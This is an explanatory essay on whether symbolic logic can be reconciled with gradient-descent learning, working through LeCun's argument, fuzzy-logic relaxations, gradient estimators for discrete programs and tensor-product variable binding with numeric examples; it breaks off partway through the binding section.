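# Symbols or vectors: whether logic can be reconciled with learning by gradient descent

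## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence researchers have long had two rival views of knowledge. On the symbolic view, knowledge is a set of statements in a formal language, and a program reasons by deriving further statements from them according to rules. On the neural-network view, knowledge is a large set of numbers, the strengths of the connections between simple computing units, and training adjusts those numbers until the network gives good answers. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. LeCun argues that the symbolic view is incompatible with the way neural networks learn. He favours replacing symbols with vectors (lists of numbers) and logic with continuous functions, an idea he credits to Hinton.

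The argument is short, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately. The oldest example in logic is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to tell them apart.

### One inference, done twice

Socrates is a man. All men are mortal. Therefore Socrates is mortal. A logician would write the two premises as "man(Socrates)" and "for every x, if man(x) then mortal(x)".

"Socrates", "man" and "mortal" are symbols here, meaning discrete tokens with no internal structure, whose meaning lies in their relations to other tokens. Logic is a set of rules for deriving new symbolic expressions from given ones by their form alone. The derivation takes two steps. First, the reasoner replaces x with "Socrates", which gives "if man(Socrates) then mortal(Socrates)". This is an example of variable binding, which means recording which item fills which role, such as who hit whom in "John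 hit Mary". Then the reasoner applies modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. Neither step depends on what the words mean, so the derivation would work just as well with nonsense words. If someone else is added to the list of men, his mortality follows as firmly as that of Socrates. The premises themselves have to come from outside logic.

The same inference can be made with vectors. Suppose that a network has three units for representing individuals. The numbers that a group of units holds at one moment form its activity vector. Suppose this vector is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) for Socrates, (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) for Plato and (0, 0.9, 0.1) for Mount Olympus. The network multiplies each activity by its own adjustable number, called a weight, and adds the products to get a score z. It then converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). We interpret y as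 the degree to which the network classifies the individual as mortal. When all three weights are zero, y is 0.5 for every individual.

Training starts with the example that Socrates is mortal, so y should have been 1. A convenient measure of the error is −ln y, which falls to zero as y approaches 1. This error is differentiable, meaning it has a slope at each point, so a small change in a weight gives a predictable small change in the error. The slope with respect to each weight is (y − 1) times the corresponding activity. Moving every weight against its slope, with a step size of 1, gives weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.35, and the output for Socrates rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The output for Plato, about whom the network has received no information, also rises to 0.66. The output for Mount Olympus rises only to 0.53.

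Gradient-based learning adjusts a system's numerical parameters in small steps that follow the slope of its error downwards. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a paper about reading handwriting and bank cheques, gives the general method. A loss function measures the gap between desired and actual output. Each update subtracts from the parameters a small multiple of the loss function's gradient, the list of its slopes, one per parameter. In a system built of several modules, each module has to be differentiable almost everywhere, in both its parameters and its inputs, because backpropagation passes the slopes backwards from the output through every module in turn.

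The vector version of the syllogism has no expression that corresponds to "all men are mortal". Whatever the network has learned of that generalisation is stored in three weights, and its conclusions come in degrees. Plato's mortality score rises because his vector resembles that of Socrates. Zeus's score would also rise, to 0.65, if he had the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.7), and only a correcting example would bring it down again. Unlike the logician, the toy network answers only a single question, about one individual at a time, and it could not distinguish "John hit Mary" from "Mary hit John".

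### LeCun's statement of 2019

LeCun stated the argument compactly in a 2019 podcast interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. Asked whether neural networks can be made to reason, he said he had no doubt, since brains do it. He saw two open questions: how to make them reason, and how much prior structure a designer has to build into the network for something like human reasoning to emerge from learning.

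LeCun then said that our models of reasoning that rest on logic are discrete and "therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning". He had nothing against discrete mathematics as such, but he believed strongly in gradients and did not believe in kinds of learning that don't use them. If discrete rules have no gradient, it follows that gradient descent cannot learn them, but not that nothing can. LeCun relied on his belief about learning in general to rule out other methods.

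His other complaint was about where symbolic knowledge comes from. He thought variables with values, and rules that constrain them, were too rigid and too brittle. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Edward Shortliffe prints some of MYCIN's rules in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under Rule 37, roughly, if an organism's identity is not known with certainty, and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the class enterobacteriaceae. The 0.8 is a "certainty factor", on a scale from −1 to +1. The program had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

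LeCun described these numbers as probabilities attached to rules. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the book about the MYCIN project, the team began with probability theory but came to reject a purely probabilistic reading. This hardly affects LeCun's objection, which was to the labour of getting the rules at all. That labour is usually called knowledge acquisition. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, defines it as transferring problem-solving expertise from a source into a program and transforming it in the process. The source may be a human expert, a textbook, a database or the programmer's own experience. LeCun called reliance on the expert "essentially impractical", and his interviewer added that it does not scale. Systems built on conditional probabilities have the same problem. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter,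 describes their "knowledge bottleneck" and points out that for many tasks there is no expert to interview.

LeCun's two objections to symbols are connected. Writing rules by hand would be a tolerable way to start if a program could then extend and repair them from data, but symbols are supposedly incompatible with learning. Hinton's suggestion, as LeCun relayed it, was to treat a symbol as a pattern of activity over a group of units, and an inference as a continuous function from patterns to patterns. This removes the incompatibility, because the whole system can then be trained. LeCun recommended a paper by his colleague Léon Bottou on how a system might combine such patterns repeatedly.

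He admitted that this was a direction rather than a design, saying that if he had precise ideas, "we'd be building it right now". He said a reasoning network would need a working memory for facts and episodes, and a second network that fetches items from the memory, processes them and repeats the cycle, since a chain of reasoning updates one's knowledge step by step. He thought the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, fell short here because its fixed number of layers limits the number of steps. He also counted planning as reasoning. Given a model of the world and a function that scores how bad an outcome is, a system can search for the sequence of actions with the lowest score.

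### What a vector adds to a symbol

The case for vectors rests as much on what happened to Plato in the example above as on trainability, and Hinton had been making that point since the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two codings. In a local coding, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern shares much of it, the network also tends to infer that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. With local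 coding, a change at the chimpanzee unit leaves the gorilla unit as it was, so the designer has to add another mechanism to get the same effects.

All of this depends on similar things having similar vectors, and in early demonstrations the experimenter chose the vectors to make this so. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had a network learn them instead. He trained it by backpropagation to complete propositions about two family trees of identical shape, each with twelve people. Given one person and a relationship, the network had to produce the second person. Each person was a single active unit at the input, so any two people were equally similar, as any two symbols are. The network learned to translate these inputs into internal patterns that explicitly represented features of the people which the propositions had only implied. Hinton describes how such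 features can support what he calls micro-inferences. For example, a unit that becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age can push the answer towards an old person. Such a unit works rather like a small rule, but it applies by degrees and contributes to many propositions at once.

In their *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the same effect in networks trained on real text. Networks that learn to predict the next word in news stories end up with very similar vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and for Sweden and Norway. The older statistical method counted how often short sequences of words occurred. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible sequences of three, and because the method treated each word as an atom, it couldn't use examples of meetings on Tuesday to make predictions about meetings on Wednesday.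 In the logic-inspired tradition, they write, the only property of a symbol is whether it is identical to another, and to reason with symbols one must bind them to the variables of "judiciously chosen rules of inference". Neural networks instead use large activity vectors and weight matrices to perform fast, intuitive inference. They argue that the early success of neural machine translation raises serious doubt about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions, and they end by calling for new methods to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors.

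Six years later, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) restated the contrast with a different pair of weekdays in their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. If Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on other vectors, so a network generalises automatically from one to the other. They added that people still use symbols to communicate, and that the network converts these into vectors when it receives them. They were also more open about what was missing. Deep learning did best at perception and other tasks that people find effortless, while its use for tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". They listed the goals of symbolic AI, including knowledge in pieces that a reasoner can recombine, and the manipulation of abstract variables, types and instances. Getting networks to do all of this with real-valued vectors was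 still their aim in 2021.

"Replace" is also a stronger word than Hinton once used. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues warned against seeing distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes such as semantic networks (graphs of concepts joined by labelled relations). They preferred to see them as one way of implementing such schemes in parallel hardware, with some powerful extra properties. *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists two earlier papers whose titles suggest the same view, one from 1981 on implementing semantic networks and one from 1985, with David Touretzky, called "Symbols among the neurons". A network that implements a symbol system in vectors is very different from one that works without anything resembling symbols, but both would satisfy LeCun's demand for trainability.

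### Four claims

The argument as LeCun and his colleagues give it contains at least four claims:

1. Discrete rules give no gradient.
2. Symbolic knowledge has to be written by hand, because the search for formulas that fit the data explodes combinatorially.
3. Vectors and continuous functions can do the work of symbols and logic.
4. Networks can learn to do so with little built-in structure.

Claim 1 can be checked with calculus, by writing a logical rule as a function and looking at its slope. The remaining practical question is how much a relaxation can help. A relaxation is a continuous function that replaces a discrete one so that there is a useful slope to follow.

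The reason given in claim 2 resembles a remark by LeCun and colleagues in 1998, that a reasonably smooth, continuous function is generally much easier to minimise than a discrete, combinatorial one. It does not come from the interview. MYCIN illustrates how large a discrete search space can be. In 1975 it had 65 clinical parameters. If each is treated as a yes-or-no question, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore the parameter, so a single rule has 3^65 possible conditions, or about 10^31. The space of possible weights in a neural network is vast too, but the slope of the function being minimised indicates which way to adjust them. Whether a search through formulas can find comparable guidance is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence comes from programs that learn rules from examples. These include Meta-DENDRAL, an old program from MYCIN's research group that learned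 if-then rules, which Allen Newell mentions in his *Foreword* to the MYCIN book. They also include neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with an explicit symbolic component.

Claim 3 is about what is possible, so a construction can support it, such as a method for storing "John loves Mary" in a vector and recovering each part with its role. Looking inside trained networks is also relevant, since it may show what, if anything, functions as variables in them. However, a construction doesn't show what a network will learn in training, because even if some setting of the weights performs a piece of logic perfectly, gradient descent may never reach it.

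Claim 4 concerns that possibility and draws on the widest range of evidence. Mathematicians can prove which logical functions gradient descent will or will not learn in a reasonable time. A common test case is the parity function, which says whether an odd or an even number of certain input bits are 1. Experimenters can check trained networks for systematicity, which means that a system able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". Researchers can also list what designers put in by hand in the systems that reason well. LeCun described the amount of necessary structure as the subject of a big debate, which he was having with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among others, but nobody in that debate argues that no structure is needed. The main message of the 1998 paper is that designers should rely more on learning and less on hand-crafting, but it also states that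 no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. The network it recommends for reading digits has assumptions about two-dimensional shapes built into its connections.

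## Why a logical rule gives no gradient, and three ways around it

Claim 1, that discrete rules give no gradient, is easy to test on a small rule such as logical AND, which is true if and only if both inputs are true. Riegel (2021), in *Neural=Symbolic*, a set of IBM Research slides, notes that McCulloch and Pitts meant the first artificial neuron, from 1943, as a model of logic gates like AND. The neuron adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The perceptron of 1958 added weights and a way to learn them.

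Suppose such a unit has a threshold of 1 and two weights of 0.4, and both inputs are 1. The weighted total is 0.8, so the output is 0. It should have been 1, so the squared error is 1. If we raise one weight to 0.41, the total becomes 0.81, but the output is still 0 and the error is still 1. The error stays at 1 until the two weights add up to 1, where it drops to 0. The slope of the error is therefore zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them.

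The step function has a slope almost everywhere, so it formally passes the test that LeCun and colleagues set in 1998 for the modules of a trainable system, but that slope is zero. In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) make the same point about programs that find the shortest route or the best tour. Making a road slightly longer usually leaves the best route unchanged, but in rare cases changes it drastically. So claim 1 is right about hard rules, except that the gradient usually exists but is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

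The perceptron's learning rule can train a unit even where the slope is zero. It adds to each weight a multiple of the error times the input, which doesn't involve the slope, and it would soon correct this unit's errors. But the rule requires the unit's correct output, and in a network of several layers the data supply correct outputs only for the last layer.

Suppose we replace the step with the sigmoid, the S-shaped function from the Socrates example, and apply it to the total minus the threshold. The output y is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45. The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is −2(1 − y) × y(1 − y), or about −0.27, so one gradient descent step of size 1 raises both weights to 0.67. Gradient descent with the sigmoid has found weights that work with the hard threshold. They compute AND correctly for all four combinations of inputs, because two inputs of 1 give a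 total of 1.34, which is above the threshold, and a single 1 gives 0.67, which is below it.

However, the continuous version does not compute AND exactly. With the new weights, it outputs 0.59 when both inputs are true and 0.42 when only one is, and this difference can easily be lost when the outputs feed into further units. Riegel notes that softening the step breaks the connection to classical logic. To restore it, he counts any value above some level as true and any value below a matching level as false, and constrains the weights during training so that the unit acts as a proper logic gate on such values. This does not settle what a value like 0.6 should mean.

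### Relaxing the rule with fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true), and it has been around for much longer than deep learning. Its connectives are functions that agree with classical logic when all the inputs are 0 or 1. Many functions do that. Here are the three most common forms of AND, for statements with truth values a and b:

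| Form | Formula | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | Slopes in a and b | Value at a = 0.4, b = 0.3 | Slopes in a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | 0.27 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The Łukasiewicz form has strong slopes at the first point and none at the second. It is flat wherever a + b is less than 1, which is half of all possible pairs, so it partly brings back the problem it was meant to solve. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), by Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen, proves that with n inputs the slope is nonzero on only 1/n! of the possible combinations of values. This matters because "all ravens are black" amounts to a long AND with one input per object. With ten objects, the fraction is about one in 3.6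 million, and the ten truth values have to average more than 0.9 before training can improve them.

The minimum always has a slope, but only for its lowest input. In the paper's example, if someone has tipped red paint over one raven, the entire learning signal goes into training the network to classify that raven as black. The minimum can also trap gradient descent. Suppose the formula is "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", with a at 0.4, b at 0.2 and c at 0.1. Training raises a until it passes 0.5, then the slope reverses and pushes a back down. From random starting values, gradient descent made this formula fully true only 88.8% of the time.

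The slope of the product ab with respect to a is b, so the product is flat in a only when b is exactly zero. But the slope is small in both inputs when both are low, which is when the rule is most clearly broken. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because log(ab) = log a + log b, and the slope in a becomes 1/a whatever b is. A truth value of 0.1 then gets ten times the slope of a truth value of 1. The result is the same −ln y error used to train the Socrates network, summed over objects.

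Slopes like these can produce what looks like deduction. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) gives the example of a network that classifies a traffic light as both red and green. Suppose it gives red 0.6 and green 0.9. In product form, the rule "not both" has the truth value 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Its slope is −0.9 with respect to red and −0.6 with respect to green, so training lowers red, the less confident answer, faster.

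Rules of the form "if a then b", whose product version is 1 − a + ab, are less straightforward. For the rule that men are mortal, let a = 0.9 be the degree to which the network classifies Socrates as a man and b = 0.3 the degree to which it classifies him as mortal. The rule's truth value is then 0.37. Its slope in b is a, or 0.9, so training raises "mortal", which corresponds to modus ponens. Its slope in a is −(1 − b), or −0.7, so training also lowers "man", which corresponds to modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and not-Q to not-P.

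Whether "mortal" rises to 1 or "man" falls to 0 depends on where training starts. If both truth values can move freely in very small steps, a² − (1 − b)² stays constant. When "man" starts at 0.9 and "mortal" at 0.3, "mortal" rises to 1 and "man" falls to 0.57. When they start at 0.5 and 0.2, "man" falls to 0 and "mortal" rises only to 0.38. In the second case, the rule becomes fully true because "Socrates is a man" is now false in the network.

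Lowering the network's confidence in the premise is often the right correction. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, point out that far more things are neither black nor ravens than are ravens, so when a network reports a white raven, the object is probably not a raven. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, of which only 1% had labels. They added rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit", and trained the network to make the rules true on the unlabelled images. The network recognised 95.0% of test digits without rules and 96.9% with rules in the form 1 − a + ab. About 92% of the gradient went into lowering premises, and 99% of that was in the right direction.

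They also tried the Gödel implication, which equals 1 when a ≤ b and b otherwise. Its slope with respect to the premise is zero, so training on it can only raise conclusions. Only 7% of its gradient was in the right direction, and accuracy fell to 90.6%, below that of a network with no rules at all. Preventing training from lowering premises is therefore a bad fix. A smoothed variant of 1 − a + ab, with weaker slopes where the rule already holds, did best at 97.3%.

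Every relaxation also gives up some laws of logic. Van Krieken and colleagues check six laws of implication. The form 1 − a + ab violates only the law that every statement implies itself. If p has the truth value 0.5, "if p then p" gets 0.75 instead of 1. The Gödel implication satisfies that law but violates contraposition, the equivalence of "if p then q" and "if not-q then not-p". The Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − a + b, 1), satisfies all six and reached 97.0% in the same test, but it is flat wherever a is below b, and it is paired with the Łukasiewicz AND, which is flat on half its range. When p is 0.5, "p and p" should also be 0.5, but the Łukasiewicz AND gives 0 and the product gives 0.25. The minimum gives the correct 0.5, but it also gives 0.5 for "p and not-p", which is 0 in classical logic.

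The longer study, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, suggests that the logics that best preserve classical equivalences are not the easiest to train. Taking AND, OR, "if" and "all" from a single family preserves many of these equivalences, but only the product family worked well, with 96.5% against a baseline of 95.2%. Mixing operators from different families gave better results, up to 98.0% with a larger set of rules. But in a mixed system, two ways of writing the same rule can have different truth values and different slopes, so the wording of a rule affects what the network learns. The gains were also modest by the standards of the time. The paper cites a competing method, Ladder Networks, that reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

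### Probabilities over discrete choices

A truth value of 0.5 in fuzzy logic does not mean a 50% chance. If the chance of rain is 0.5, the chance of "rain or rain" is still 0.5, but the Łukasiewicz form of OR, min(a + b, 1), gives it a truth value of 1. We can avoid such results by keeping the rule discrete and assigning probabilities to its inputs.

Suppose that a network outputs a probability p that some symbol is true. A discrete program then takes the symbol, true or false, applies whatever rules it likes and returns a loss: L(1) if the symbol is true and L(0) if it is false. The expected loss is

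pL(1) + (1 − p)L(0),

and its slope in p is L(1) − L(0). To get that slope we run the program twice, once with each value, and subtract. We never differentiate the program. It could be a threshold, a lookup table or a thousand lines of code full of if-statements. Backpropagation takes over from p and carries the slope into the network as usual.

With several symbols, the expected loss is a sum over all combinations of their values, each weighted by its probability. For two independent symbols with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the probability that both are true is 0.27, and its slopes with respect to those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, the same figures that the product form of AND gives. The two methods differ when a symbol occurs twice in a formula. The product form gives "p and p" the value p², while the sum over combinations gives p, because in each combination the program applies ordinary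 logic to definite values. The sum therefore preserves the laws of logic, but it grows quickly, with about a million combinations for twenty yes-or-no symbols.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids visiting every combination by building on a 1962 search procedure that sets one variable at a time and splits the problem into the resulting cases. An oracle checks whether the values set so far already determine the answer. For AND, once the first symbol is false, the answer is false, so the search can skip trying values for the second. The search and the oracle are discrete, but the output is a probability computed from the network's probabilities, so it has a slope in each of them.

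The same slope can also come from a calculation that doesn't look like differentiation. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) uses the symbolic part to correct the network's probabilities. The symbolic part calculates revised probabilities for the symbols, given that the rule holds, and the network then trains towards these as if they were ordinary labels. In the traffic light example, with red at 0.6 and green at 0.9, the probability that they are not both on is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. The probability that only red is on is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so given the rule, the probability of red drops to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.78 for green.

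Training red from 0.6 towards 0.13 with the standard cross-entropy loss gives a slope of 1.96. Differentiating −ln(1 − 0.6 × 0.9) with respect to red gives 0.9/0.46, which is also 1.96. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two gradients agree for any rule, as long as the revised probabilities are exact. Approximate probabilities change the training signal. In a test on adding four-digit numbers, accuracy fell from 93% to 33% when they replaced exact inference with a shortcut that finds only the most probable assignment.

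When there are too many combinations to sum, an alternative is to sample them, but a single sample is a definite value and has no slope. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, solves this by using the slope of the sample's probability. It draws the symbols at random according to the network's probabilities, runs the discrete program, and multiplies the resulting loss by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of that draw. For a single symbol, the estimate is L(1)/p when the draw is true and −L(0)/(1 − p) when it is false. The draws occur with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average estimate is L(1) − L(0), as before. Bengio's *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) gives a simple formula for an unbiased but noisy estimate of this kind for a neuron that fires at random.

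The noise can be severe. Let p be 0.3, with a loss of 0 if the symbol is true and 1 if it is false, so that the exact slope is −1. The two possible estimates are 0 and −1.43, so the noise is manageable. Adding 10 to both losses leaves the exact slope unchanged, but the estimates become 33.3 and −15.7. They still average −1, but their standard deviation is about 22, and estimating the slope to within about 0.1 would take some 50,000 draws. Subtracting a typical loss before multiplying removes most of this noise, and Seibt and colleagues list other estimators that reduce the variance by averaging exactly over part of the problem.

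Strict rules create a further difficulty that no such adjustment fully removes. If twenty symbols must all be true and each has a probability of 0.5, only about one draw in a million satisfies the rule. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, every other draw contributes a gradient estimate of exactly zero. Although introducing probabilities removed the flat region, long runs of samples still provide no information for learning. Seibt and colleagues address this on Sudoku by giving partial credit for the fraction of constraints that a sampled grid satisfies, which again replaces the strict rule with a looser one.

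### Surrogate gradients

Another way is to keep the hard rule when computing the output but use a made-up slope, called a surrogate gradient, when passing the error back. The crudest version, the straight-through estimator, treats the threshold as if its output equaled its input. In the AND example, the output was 0 and the target 1, so the squared error has a slope of −2 with respect to the output. The estimator passes this slope through the threshold unchanged, so the slope for each weight is also −2. One step of size 0.1 raises both weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and the unit now outputs 1.

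*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), by Bengio and colleagues, credits this idea to a lecture Hinton gave in 2012. LeCun was relaying Hinton's remedy for the incompatibility, and Hinton had also proposed this way to train through hard thresholds without removing them. The estimator is biased, meaning its average differs from the true slope. It has the right sign for a single layer, but may not with more layers.

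The crude replacement described above has some justification. If random noise is added to the total before the threshold, the unit fires with a probability that rises smoothly with the total. For noise with a suitable distribution, this curve is exactly the sigmoid, so the AND unit with a total of 0.8 would fire 45% of the time. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses this connection to interpret surrogate gradients as approximations to the true gradient of a noisy network. It also warns that researchers use "straight-through" for both the crude replacement and a more principled estimator for neurons that fire at random.

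The bias matters more in some cases than in others. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, but that an unbiased alternative did significantly better on certain tasks. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stalled below about 93% with the simplest straight-through estimator in the hidden layer. It rose above 98% with a different estimator there and straight-through only at the output. This fits the 2013 warning about passing the made-up slope through more than one layer.

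*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) also makes hard choices, but it trains the confidence behind each choice. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits as 3, with confidence 0.8, and 5, with confidence 0.6. A table of sums gives 8. The system's confidence in that answer is the lower of the two, 0.6, following the minimum form of AND. If 8 is wrong, training lowers that confidence until the network chooses a different digit. Training can do this because the confidence has a useful slope, even though the choice of digit doesn't. The same method can also learn the table's entries, so the rules don't have to be written in advance.

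For larger discrete programs there is a neater trick, which Vlastelica and colleagues developed for solvers that choose the cheapest option from a finite set. Imagine two routes. A network looking at a map estimates that route A costs 3 and route B costs 4, so the solver picks A, but the correct answer is B. Nudging the costs changes nothing. The method instead makes a deliberately large change, in the direction that would reduce the error, and runs the solver again. It adds an amount λ to the cost of A and subtracts λ from the cost of B. With λ = 2 the costs become 5 and 2, and the solver picks B. The surrogate slope for each cost is

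−(1/λ) × (old choice − new choice),

where each choice is 1 for the selected route and 0 for the other. This gives −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the network learns to estimate a higher cost for A and a lower one for B.

The backward pass needs only one extra call to the solver. Any existing solver can be used unmodified, provided that the total cost is a weighted sum of the parts chosen. A larger λ gives a signal more often but follows the original problem less closely. With λ = 0.2, the second run would have picked A again and the slope would have been zero, which is correct but provides nothing to learn from. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20 in their experiments.

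Implicit maximum likelihood estimation, or I-MLE, is a closely related method. It adds random noise to the scores before calling the solver, shifts the scores in the direction that would reduce the error, calls the solver again with the same noise, and divides the difference between the two answers by λ. The noise flips near-ties in some runs and not in others, so averaging over runs gives a graded signal. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes I-MLE as an extension of the straight-through estimator to more complex choices. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, found the method especially sensitive to the step size and proposed adjusting it automatically during training.

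### What remains of claim 1

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (November 2026), Marra, Genevès and colleagues list "the symbolic component must be differentiable" as the first misconception. They argue that training needs a gradient for the neural network's parameters, but that getting one doesn't require differentiating the reasoning procedure. They cite the search in DPNL, the revised probabilities of EM-NeSy, black-box solvers, I-MLE and abductive learning. In abductive learning, a logical reasoner revises the network's guesses until they are consistent with the rules, and the network then trains on the revised guesses.

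Marra and Genevès each helped develop one of the methods on that list, so they are not neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority. Anyone can check in a line of algebra that the slope L(1) − L(0) is correct for any discrete program. LeCun is therefore too quick to infer "incompatible with gradient-based learning" from "discrete".

A hard rule passes back no useful gradient of its own, and every way of supplying one has a drawback. Fuzzy relaxations change the logic, exact probabilities can take exponentially long to compute, sampling gives noisy gradients, and surrogate gradients are biased. These drawbacks can be trivial for a small set of rules but may be prohibitive for a large one. In that case, LeCun's preference for functions that are smooth from the start looks like a reasonable engineering judgement, though calculus doesn't require it.

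The misconception argument is also mostly about training a network to supply symbols to existing rules. It barely addresses where the rules come from, which is the subject of claim 2. Even with a correct gradient, the network may attach the wrong meanings to the symbols. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network is given three images of digits and learns only from the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by classifying every image as 0.

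## Whether vectors can hold structured knowledge

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (3, 1) and Mary by the vector (1, 2). The obvious way to represent both at once is to add the vectors, which gives (4, 3). But the sum is the same whether John hit Mary or Mary hit John, because addition ignores order. A symbolic program avoids the problem by writing hit(John, Mary), where the position of each name shows its role. Claim 3, that vectors and continuous functions can do the work of symbols and logic, therefore depends on whether vectors can do variable binding, which here means attaching each name to its role.

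### The argument from systematicity

The best-known challenge on this point is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which attacked "connectionism", the use of neural networks as models of the mind. Its first premise is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't either. They did not expect to find a creature that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

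Their explanation for this pattern is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. If a thought can have the form "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who can form one of these thoughts has what they need to form the other. If thoughts had no parts, there would be no more reason for the two abilities to go together than for people who understand "rabbit" to understand "tree".

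The remaining premise is that connectionist representations have no such parts. In a network diagram, a line from X to Y means only that activity in X affects activity in Y. It can't mean that X is a part of Y, as "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where it represents the world. They think it has a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with a grammar.

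Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a solution that Hinton had suggested. A network could have one unit for John as the agent (the one who acts) and another for John as the patient (the one acted on). But only the designer's labels connect these two units, so a network could easily have one without the other, and systematicity remains unexplained. The method also can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both use the same units. Adding a unit for every combination, such as "the one who loves Mary", would take about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

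They accepted that networks can represent structure, since a designer can build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of artificial neurons and run a symbolic program on it. But then the symbolic program explains the thinking, and the network is only its hardware. So connectionist networks either lack constituent structure and fail to explain systematicity, or have it and merely implement a symbol system.

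This second outcome would disappoint someone who wants a new theory of the mind, but it matters much less to LeCun, as long as the implementation has gradients useful for learning. A Turing machine built from hard threshold units would not have them, so he needs a smoother construction.

### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) offered a way to represent the structure of a sentence with vectors. It gives a vector to each role in the sentence and to each filler, the person or thing that fills the role. It binds a role to its filler by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result, called their tensor product, is a matrix. Adding the matrices for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole sentence.

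Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the two rows.

| Sentence | Agent's matrix | Patient's matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John hit Mary | [3 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 2] | [3 1; 1 2] |
| Mary hit John | [1 0; 2 0] | [0 3; 0 1] | [1 3; 2 1] |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find out who did the hitting, we multiply the sentence matrix by the agent vector (1, 0). For "John hit Mary", the first row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The result is (3, 1), the vector for John. For "Mary hit John", the same multiplication gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead recovers the patient.

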